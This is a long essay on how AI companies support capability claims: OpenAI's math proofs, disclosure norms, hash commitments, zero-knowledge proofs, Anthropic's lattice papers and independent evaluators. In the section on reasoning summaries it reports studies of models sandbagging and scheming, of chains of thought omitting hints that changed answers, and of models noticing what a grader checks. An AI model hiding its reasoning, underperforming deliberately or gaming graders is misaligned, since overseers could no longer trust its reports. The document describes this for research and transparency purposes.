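The Navier–Stokes solution took about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would then be about $6.5 million, or more than 30,000 times the average cost of the August results. Someone who can afford to have an AI produce one of the August results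 therefore can't necessarily afford to have it produce the Navier–Stokes proof.

According to OpenAI's account, people supplied no mathematics, but they decided which problem looked most promising, which results to share and when. Those decisions are part of the result, and another team would have to copy them to repeat it.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same equations with AI help for about a year. They released a result on the Euler equations the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved its Euler problem in a totally different way. Scientific American reports, however, that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's.

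OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it. But the two had used OpenAI's products in their research, and the company can't rule out that anonymized data from that use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Dated prompts would show whether and when anyone pointed the agents toward the forced version of the problem, but not what the model had learned in training.

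The day after the announcement, the mathematician and blogger Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) that mathematicians should borrow the ethics of experimental science, where researchers describe the set-up as well as the result. He wanted OpenAI to document which agents and training data it had used, what prompts it had given the agents, and when. Other mathematicians could then adopt the method, disputes about priority would be easier to settle, and journals could treat a proof that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that required human insight.

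Woit first wrote that such announcements came with no information about how the result was achieved. That was too harsh, and he added a link to OpenAI's outline when a reader sent it. But the outline contains no prompts. OpenAI had offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge, the two people with the most reason to look. This was a serious offer, but it was of no use to anyone else. A commenter on Woit's blog also complained that Alpöge had not released prompts or transcripts for his own results with Claude, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

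### What the 722 manuscripts came with

By late September OpenAI had announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them. It had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent, unpaid group of nine at the Institute for Advanced Study, according to AGMAI's website.

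AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on September 29, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Companies that do so anyway should disclose the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group also encourages them to release the model's first outputs, unedited. When a company releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and say how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

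AGMAI asks companies to cite the paper that first introduced an idea, even if the model rediscovered it independently. Under that rule, Miller would be cited without anyone having to establish what Astra had read.

OpenAI published its results a week later, on October 6. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and the company disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed a single procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Summaries of the model's reasoning covered ten of the families.

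OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI also did not name the model.

| Record | Ten results, August | Navier–Stokes, September | 722 manuscripts, October |
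|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Withheld | Outline only; full set offered to two mathematicians | Withheld |
| Reasoning | Model's narration of each solution | Outline of the agents' work | Summaries for 10 of 372 families |
| Human role | Preparing manuscripts, helping with Lean | Choosing problems, moving agents and ideas between groups | One prompt to one agent for nearly every paper, by OpenAI's account |
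| Computing | About $2,000 in total for the solutions | About 130 billion output tokens | Average per result |
| Denominator | Withheld | All open Millennium problems and a few others | About 4,000 |

The 4,000 was the most valuable new number. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this is not quite a success rate, because a family may answer more than one of the problems and the model may have solved others that OpenAI didn't consider significant enough to publish. The total does help estimate the time required. If every attempt took three hours, the whole exercise took 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each published family instead of three. AGMAI had also asked about failures on problems of comparable difficulty, which a single total doesn't show.

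Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI hadn't explained its "same procedure" and that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He was right about the procedure, since readers couldn't tell, for instance, whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly after Lean rejected it. But he overstated the complaint about the failure rate, because the 4,000 figure gives at least a rough idea of it.

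The claim about one prompt and one agent is the hardest to assess. If it is true, these papers involved hardly any human guidance, unlike the Navier–Stokes effort. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks on the Riemann proof the following month, advised people to treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could replicate the results. Publishing the prompts would have shown whether those prompts contained mathematical hints, but it would not have proved the claim, because a company could leave out the unsuccessful ones.

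The correctness of many of the papers was also still in question. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains the lower number in its title by reporting that, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI keeps the old versions public, so readers can at least see what people or models changed after publication.

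Later that month, OpenAI announced three more results and a new way of publishing them. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already handed the work to experts it calls "shepherds" for completion. This should produce better papers, but it also makes the first draft more important as evidence. Once an expert has repaired the argument, added the references and rewritten the introduction, the published version no longer shows what the model could do without help.

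### Building the evidence in

This evidence is easier to collect during the work than to reconstruct later. For the First Proof test in February 2026, eleven mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from their own research (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). The solutions were not in print, so a model could not find them in the literature, as GPT-5 had done with other problems. A company also could not quietly drop the problems its model failed, because outsiders had fixed the list in advance.

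OpenAI published attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI judged at least five likely to be correct and withdrew its confidence in another, while specialists were still examining several more. Readers therefore know that the score was between about five and nine out of ten, whereas nobody knows that much about the August results.

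The test did not control how much people helped. OpenAI ran its own model and described the human supervision as limited, with researchers sometimes prompting the model. A customer who gave the same ten problems to a public chatbot might get much worse results, because the model, the amount of computing and the person choosing the prompts would differ. OpenAI said it looked forward to discussing "a more rigorous experiment" with the organizers. Having an outsider run the models would solve most of these problems, if the company gave them access to the model it wanted to advertise.

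Individual mathematicians can do more with less effort. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, a member of the Leiden working group, published a paper that labels each paragraph as written by a person or an AI and links to the transcripts. The labels alone show who wrote a paragraph, but not necessarily who had the idea. An AI may have written up a person's idea, or the reverse. Readers can check the transcripts for evidence of where an idea came from. This works well for one paper and a handful of conversations, but much less well for 10,000 agents.

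In cryptography, Chris Peikert has called for researchers to publish failed attacks. Failures are more valuable there than in most of mathematics, because trust in a cipher depends partly on how many capable attackers have tried and failed to break it. Suppose a company spends $100,000 attacking each of 20 schemes and breaks one. If it publishes all 20 attempts instead of only the success, readers learn not just that one scheme is weak, but also that the model's success rate was 5%, that the break cost $2 million once the failures are counted, and that 19 schemes withstood a serious attempt. Those 19 failures are weak evidence that the schemes are secure, since the next model may break them, and they are useful only if the company describes what the model tried.

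### The case against asking for everything

Several commenters on Woit's proposal thought he was asking too much. One pointed out that anyone can recheck a formal proof, which makes it more reproducible than most mathematical research. Nobody expects human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible, and journals print proofs without requiring an account of how the crucial idea arose. Another commenter, Michael Bussmann, asked why we should demand more of a language model than of our colleagues. He added that few people could repeat a $10 million computation even with every prompt, just as few can rebuild a particle collider.

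These are good arguments about theorems, but OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence about its models' progress. The proof can't support that claim without some account of how the model produced it. If OpenAI had published the proof without mentioning AI, mathematicians would have had no more right to its prompts than to Buckmaster's notebooks. Woit replied that reproducibility wasn't his main concern, and that he wanted mathematicians to understand the new tools well enough to decide how to deal with them.

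Full disclosure can also fail to help readers check a claim, because the record can be too long to read. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6.5 million hours to read them. Most readers would never open the archive, even with AI models to search it. A mathematician who asked a chatbot to tidy up one lemma would find it more work to provide a complete log than to deal with the lemma.

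Most of what Woit and AGMAI want is much smaller than that. For the October results, the prompts are short if OpenAI's description of them is accurate, and the 4,000 problems, with the outcome and computing time for each, would fit in a spreadsheet.

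## Backing a claim without publishing the evidence

Publishing the evidence for a capability claim can sometimes cause harm. If an AI finds a way into an operating system that millions of people use, the best evidence is a working attack, but publishing it before a fix exists would give criminals access to it. The claimant can still give readers something to check, either now or later.

### Sealing a text with a hash

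A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the file, or find two files with the same hash.

A commitment uses a hash as a sealed envelope. Suppose the company with the 70% claim wants to fix its result today and reveal it next year:

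1. It writes the text, "The agent solved 35 of 50 tasks."
2. It generates a long random number and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the number to the text, hashes the two together, and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
4. Next year it publishes the text and the number. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

The company needs the random number because the text is easy to guess. A test of 50 tasks has only 51 possible scores, so anyone who knew the wording could hash all 51 sentences and see which one matched. If the company adds a 128-bit random number, that person would have to search about 10^40 combinations.

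The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi left out this step on November 30, 2026, when he posted on X that he had an advance copy of research that Anthropic was about to publish. He included a hash of the paper's title so that he could prove this later. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) reports that another researcher, Michael Debono, then posted a 16-word title about quantum algorithms for lattices whose hash matched. Drafts had been circulating for two weeks, and anyone who had heard a possible title could check it against the hash, even though nobody could have guessed the title blindly.

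The match is good evidence that Kobeissi knew the title before publication, but it doesn't show that he had read or understood the paper. A commitment also covers only the exact text. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* gives a different title for the draft, beginning with "Galactic". If Kobeissi had hashed that title, his hash would not have matched the one Debono posted.

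A dishonest claimant can also make several commitments and open only the most favorable one. The company could publish 51 hashes, one for each possible score, and later reveal whichever it preferred. Readers need to know how many commitments a claimant has made, and the claimant should promise to open all of them. A company that wants to hide how busy its agents are could publish one hash of its logs at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened.

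A single hash can cover thousands of transcripts. The company hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. For the 6,390 transcripts in UK AISI's cybersecurity study, this would take 13 rounds of pairing. To reveal one transcript later while keeping the rest secret, the company publishes it with the 13 other hashes that a reader needs to recompute the final one.

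With this method, an outsider can choose which transcripts to inspect after the company has committed to all of them, so the company can't alter them first. If four of the agent's 35 successes used answers copied from the internet, a random sample of ten successes would include at least one of the four about 76% of the time.

### Anthropic's 15 sealed files

Anthropic has used commitments to back claims about software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws it found were still unfixed, so the researchers could describe only a few in detail. They published 15 hashes of reports and working demonstrations for some of the others. The subjects of the hashed files include web browsers, the Linux kernel, a phone's lock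 screen and cryptography libraries.

Carlini and colleagues say that the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents, and that the files could even be empty. Because the 15 hashes are all different, at most one file could be empty, but the others could contain gibberish. Until Anthropic publishes the files, readers know only that it had 15 files on April 7, 2026, and what it says they contain.

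Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. On July 17 the post still showed all 15 hashes, including one for a flaw that had become public on the morning the post was published. Anthropic was still within its limit, which would run until August 20 for a flaw reported on April 7. But the post doesn't give the date of each report, so outsiders can't tell when a particular document is overdue.

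Even if all 15 files turn out to describe real, serious flaws, they won't establish that there are thousands. Better evidence comes from security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic sends the most severe findings to its reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

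Carlini and colleagues also published attacks that were safe to release, in place of the ones they kept secret. They gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, all from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of them. The researchers explained two of these attacks in full, since fixes had been available for over a year. Outsiders can study these two, but they are weaker evidence than attacks on unknown flaws, because the model may have read about the known flaws. In a few cases, it referred to published instructions.

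Making a commitment costs almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up the two old attacks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets readers check a fact about a hidden text without waiting for anyone to reveal it. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a friend who can't tell red from green. The friend holds both balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who can see the colors always knows the answer. Someone who is guessing is right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly in 20 straight rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ in color but never learns which is red.

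In the computer version, the claimant proves that it knows a secret input that makes a public checking program output "yes". Modern systems usually derive the friend's random choices from a hash of the claimant's own earlier messages, so the claimant can post the proof as a single file that anyone can check without a conversation.

For a software attack, the checking program could simulate the vulnerable computer and output "yes" if the secret input gives an outsider control of it. For a quantum circuit, which is a list of operations for a quantum computer, the program could count the operations and try the circuit on test inputs, which an ordinary computer can do if the circuit only performs arithmetic. Readers would learn that the claimant has a circuit of a certain size that gave the right answers on those inputs, without seeing its design. They would still not know whether anyone could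 build a quantum computer to run it.

The result depends on the checking program, which somebody has to read as carefully as the statement of a theorem in Lean. If the simulated computer lacks a defense that real ones have, the proof is valid but the attack may not work in practice. The proof also doesn't show whether a person or an AI found the attack. The public statement can also be dangerous, because it tells attackers which program has a flaw.

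Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the checking program, although checking the finished proof is usually quick. A claimant whose attack is fast enough to run may have an option that takes less computing power. In November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. A company that could do this could ask outsiders for such a number and publish its factors. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors, without learning anything about the method. However, everyone would also learn that RSA was no longer safe.

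### Proving which model ran

The same technique can in principle show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first commits to the model's weights. It then proves, without revealing the weights, that running them on a given prompt produces the answer. Readers would no longer have to trust the developer's claim about which model it used.

The size of the computation is a serious obstacle because the proof has to cover every arithmetic operation the model performs, roughly two per weight for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The method is therefore much better suited to small models and short answers than to an agent that works for days.

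The developer also usually has to round the model's weights and simplify some calculations, because most proof systems work with whole numbers while models use approximate decimals. Rounding can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and everything the model writes afterward depends on that choice. The proof then applies to a rounded copy of the model, so somebody still has to show that the copy performs like the original.

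A developer can also use secure hardware, which takes less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes its loaded program, then signs that hash, together with the output, using a secret key from the manufacturer. A reader checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the developer claims to have run. The model runs at close to its normal speed, and the developer doesn't need to round any numbers.

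Readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its physical security. Researchers have broken several such designs, and a claimant who owns the machine has plenty of time to tamper with it. Having an independent company run the hardware would be safer. Even then, the signature covers only what happened inside the sealed area. If an agent fetched the answer from a website, the record might show a genuine model copying it.

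Neither method shows how many runs there were in total. Showing that would require the system to number every run and the developer to account for all of them.

### The lattice drafts

Readers often need an expert more than a proof, especially when they want to know what a technical result means for them. In November 2026, Anthropic had experts review a result about lattices before publishing it. Lattices are grids of points used in several encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The experts reviewed the result properly, but the public still spent days worrying about the wrong encryption method.

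According to CNN, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in the Slack channel of an MIT cryptography workshop on November 15, the night before the workshop began. (Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* dates the post to November 16.) The employee apologized for not attending and asked the group to share the draft only with close collaborators. The cryptographers analyzed it overnight, and discussion of it dominated the workshop.

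*Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* (The Straits Times) help reconstruct what the public saw over the following days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24 | Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, writes on his blog that he has heard many rumors of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He later strikes out the comment. |
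| November 28 | An app developer posts on X that, according to rumors, an AI company has cracked RSA-2048. |
| November 29 | Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posts a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The workshop's organizers rename a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results". Elon Musk says he has heard the RSA rumor "from a few people". |
| November 30 | Kobeissi says the paper isn't about RSA. That evening, Anthropic publishes four papers and the review group releases its assessment. |

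About seven hours after his post, Weis explained that he was only sharing a link. By then, the group's nearly empty website, which promised a "forthcoming statement", had added to the alarm.

### What the papers and the panel said

The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptography standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM sets up shared secret keys, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures. The algorithm is faster than earlier ones once the problem is large enough.

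The problem size at which a new attack becomes faster can be very large. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^1000 × 2^((log₂ n)²). The new attack is far faster at n = 2,048, taking 2^1121 steps instead of 2^2048, but far slower at n = 256, taking 2^1064 steps instead of 2^256. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster only at sizes nobody will ever need.

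Anthropic's attack has the same weakness. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the machine's basic units (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Such a computer would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

The standards' design also limits the attack. Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026) explains that the theoretical gain appears when the building blocks of the lattice grow. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep those blocks at a fixed dimension of 256 and increase security by using more of them.

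The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra algebraic patterns that make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Anthropic released formal proofs with its papers, according to ynet's *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת*.

The review group has 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford University and Matthew Green. It found that the new attack would take far more computing than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older methods. It also recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace any one method quickly.

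Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion on its own, but readers had good reason to want it from someone else, since a company that finds a flaw may exaggerate the discovery to impress investors or play it down to avoid blame. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the group also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, a warning that readers of Anthropic's reassurance might have missed.

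The formal proofs could not have replaced this advice. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. Lean can check a theorem about how the resources an attack needs grow, but someone who knows the standards has to judge whether a bank should change anything.

The group is not fully independent, because workshop attendees founded it and Anthropic had chosen to give them the draft. This matters less now that the papers are public and other cryptographers can disagree. If Anthropic had never published, the same 21 names would have been much weaker support.

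### The price of two weeks' silence

Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that security teams had lost sleep, written contingency plans and wasted money on consultants. Germany's cybersecurity agency investigated the RSA claim. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before the release, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

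The damage to markets is less clear. Many people blamed the rumors when Bitcoin fell to about $58,000 on November 30, but Freedom Bunker notes that it had already lost about 17% in the first half of November and had been even lower on November 21, a week before Musk's post. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid the rumors. The company therefore had little financial reason to respond quickly, though this doesn't show that it stayed silent on purpose.

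According to The Block, Kobeissi asked Anthropic why it had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the companies' silence "a clown show". Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, a member of the review group, told CNN that Anthropic's release date kept shifting. He also admitted that it had been "kind of dumb" to put up the group's website before the papers were out.

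AFP's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne argued there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long", since the result had no immediate effect on security. He is right that nobody could have misused the attack, because it would require a computer larger than the universe.

There was still a good reason to have experts check the result first, because lattice claims have caused false alarms before. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice cryptography, and experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). In July 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, released a 283-page draft with a similar claim. The security company Keyfactor reports that other researchers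 proved about two weeks later that his argument could not lead to an efficient algorithm, which is quick for a draft of that length. Checking such claims privately can spare the public this uncertainty.

Anthropic could have benefited from review and avoided most of the confusion. Once the rumors started, it could have announced that it had a theoretical result about lattices, not RSA, and given the date the papers would appear. Kobeissi said nearly as much in a few posts, and none of this information would have helped an attacker.

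Such a statement would have had to be narrow. AI companies had separately told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that people use today, so a general reassurance would have been misleading. James Lyne, who runs the security training company SANS Institute, suspects that rumors about the two matters had merged.

Knodel defends the review group and thinks commentators should have waited patiently for the disclosure. But the public can't reasonably be expected to wait for an announcement with no date, especially when the only official sign of it is a website that promises a statement.

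### Setting a date for full release

Security researchers have long limited secrecy by reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and setting a deadline after which they will publish the details. The deadline gives the software's maker a reason to hurry, and readers know when they will be able to check the claim.

Anthropic made two slightly different promises about its sealed files. In its announcement of Mythos Preview, it promises to reveal the details after a fix is in place, so it would never have to reveal them if the software's maker never fixed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues set a limit of 90 plus 45 days, which is much better because readers can tell if Anthropic misses it. A calendar date beside each hash would be better still.

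The HAWK attack in July shows how a delay can work when there is somebody to warn. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had outside academics validate the results and coordinated the release with HAWK's developers. The developers withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition the day after publication, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. By then, outsiders had the paper and could judge whether the withdrawal was justified.

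A delayed release supports a claim best when the claimant:

- states the claim now, in words that the evidence could contradict;
- publishes a commitment to the evidence, so that nobody can improve it in the meantime;
- names the date and lists the files it will release;
- gives a copy to an outsider who will publish it if the claimant doesn't;
- explains in advance what would justify an extension, and for how long.

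Without the commitment, a company could rerun its tests during the delay and release only the better results. It could also let the release date pass once people had lost interest if no one outside the company held a copy of the evidence. If nothing is released on the promised date, readers should treat the claim as unsupported, however good the original reason for secrecy was.

Delay is a problem even if the claimant keeps every promise, because people act on the claim before they can check it. Suppose the company with the 70% claim seals its tasks and transcripts in January 2027 and opens them a year later. Customers will have signed contracts by then. The company may also have withdrawn the agent it tested, and if so, readers who found the four copied answers could not rerun those tasks on it.

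## When a company keeps the evidence secret

Some companies seal their evidence and promise to open it on a set date, so that readers can eventually check the claim. More often, companies withhold the evidence without setting a date. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two usual reasons: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

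| What companies withhold | Usual reason | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training is expensive, and people can strip the safeguards from a copy | Run the model on their own machines, or keep testing it after the company retires it |
| Training data | Trade secrets; contracts with suppliers | Find out whether the test questions were in it |
| Raw reasoning | Rivals could train their own models on it | See whether the model worked out an answer, remembered it or guessed what the grader wanted |
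| Internal test sets | Contamination; hazardous content | Find wrong answers and unrepresentative tasks |
| Unreleased models | Competition; unfinished safety work | Try the model on tasks of their own |

The last omission weakens a claim about performance the most. A skeptic can write 50 new tasks and pay to run them on a model that is on sale, even if its weights are secret, but can't run them on an unreleased model. Withholding the model matters much less when outsiders can check the result itself, as they could with OpenAI's ten theorems.

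Companies disclose especially little about their training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and how people use them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero both for disclosure of its main sources of licensed data and for disclosure of what it paid for them. Anthropic discloses a little more. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists its data sources as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotators and internal data generation. But readers can't tell from these categories whether the training data included a particular benchmark.

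The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added questions and covered several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, so a developer can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM's models are not among the most capable, and it has less to lose if a rival copies them.

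### What later disclosure showed

In some older disputes, the evidence eventually became public. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had helped Deep Blue in the second game, when it passed up a chance to win material and instead shut down his counterplay. He asked for the machine's logs, but IBM refused at first.

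During the match IBM had a good reason to keep the logs secret, since they would have shown Kasparov how Deep Blue judged positions, but that reason no longer applied after the last game. IBM later put the logs online, but by then it had retired the machine and turned down a rematch, so nobody could test the logs by running Deep Blue again. The logs list the moves Deep Blue considered and the scores it gave them, and nobody has found evidence of human help in them. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov wrote that his answer to whether Deep Blue had cheated had changed from "I don't know" to "no", though he still objected to how IBM had behaved.

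IBM's claim held up, but the company faced 20 years of suspicion it could easily have avoided. When an accused party releases its logs late, a determined doubter can still say that somebody edited them. If IBM had given the arbiter a copy of the logs after each game, it would have answered that doubt without helping Kasparov.

Google DeepMind withheld the code of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It had a commercial reason to do so, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. It offered scientists a free website with a daily limit on predictions. They couldn't use the website to get predictions for potential drug molecules of their own choosing, although the model's accuracy with such molecules was one of the paper's most valuable claims. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he had asked for the code and not received it.

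By November, when the company released the code and offered the weights to academics on request, several other teams had built similar models from the published description. Outside tests have broadly confirmed that AlphaFold 3 is very accurate. But Peter Škrinjar and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and its imitators were much worse at placing drug-like molecules when their training data contained nothing similar. Nobody could have found this limit through the website, and a drug company hoping to use AlphaFold 3 on an unfamiliar target would have wanted to know about it in May.

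The third dispute never led to a test of the claim. In January 2020, researchers at Google and their partners reported in *Nature* that an AI read mammograms better than radiologists had. Compared with the original readings, it cut false alarms by 1.2 percentage points and missed cancers by 2.7 points in British data, and by 5.7 and 9.4 points in American data. That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in the same journal that other researchers could not reproduce the work without the code and details such as the learning rate (how much the model adjusts itself at each training step).

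Google's team replied that much of the missing code only moved data around and managed training on the company's own computers, so it would be of little scientific use to anyone else. The team published an addendum with more details of the method, but not the code. The reply was fairly persuasive about this infrastructure code but less so about the rest, because outsiders had to take Google's word for which code was which. The omission matters less to a hospital than it did to rival researchers, because a hospital needs to know whether the finished system works on its own patients, and it could test that with access to the system but without the code.

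Two of the three claims held up when the evidence was released, but these cases don't show how often that happens. People remember them because the claims were famous. A company that goes back to its files and finds a weak result has no reason to publish them, and people tend to forget the dispute, much as they did the one over EURISKO for 40 years.

### The reasoning and its summary

Most leading models write long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the notes, partly to protect its competitive advantage. This concern is reasonable, because a rival can train its own model on the full notes and gain some of the original model's ability for a fraction of the cost.

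A 200-word summary of 20,000 words of notes on a mathematics problem leaves out 99% of the text, and another AI model usually chooses what to omit. Like the narrations that OpenAI released with its ten theorems, the summary may omit dead ends and borrowed ideas. It may also omit a remark that the grader seems to check only the final number. A summary can also make a lucky guess look like a deduction, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell.

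OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave several outside organizations its models' raw reasoning so that they could spot scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It adds that such behavior might be visible only in that reasoning.

Even a model's raw notes are an incomplete record of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. If a model's notes show it copying an answer, it almost certainly did, but it may have copied even when the notes don't mention it.

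Outsiders who have seen a company's confidential evidence can't always share it. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was left out of the public version of METR's report on GPT-5: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some background about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. His statement is useful, but readers can't check it against the missing material.

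### Sending somebody in to look

If the public can't see the evidence, an outside assessor can examine it and report publicly. How useful the report is depends on what the assessor is allowed to see and publish.

Under OpenAI's terms in November 2025, outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviewed and approved their publications. OpenAI said it did this to protect confidential information and check facts. It offered to pay all the testers and never tied payment to results. Under the contract extracts it published, the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the contract's terms are all confidential.

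A company with the right to approve assessors' reports can mislead people even if every published report is true. It could approve ten favorable reports and withhold two unfavorable ones. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did this. But if the assessors couldn't even describe their contracts, a reader of the ten reports would have no way to know about the other two.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how the arrangement can work well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's replies to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where secret evidence influenced its conclusions. In a pilot review the year before, METR found that the reasons Anthropic gave in public justified its redactions on balance. A reader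 who trusts METR therefore learns, without seeing the hidden passages, that the redactions don't conceal anything embarrassing.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their best internal models, including their raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR could say whether redactions had affected its conclusions. But the companies could also withdraw partway. A right to withdraw is effectively a veto, because a company that dislikes an inquiry's direction can end it before there is anything to redact.

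### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

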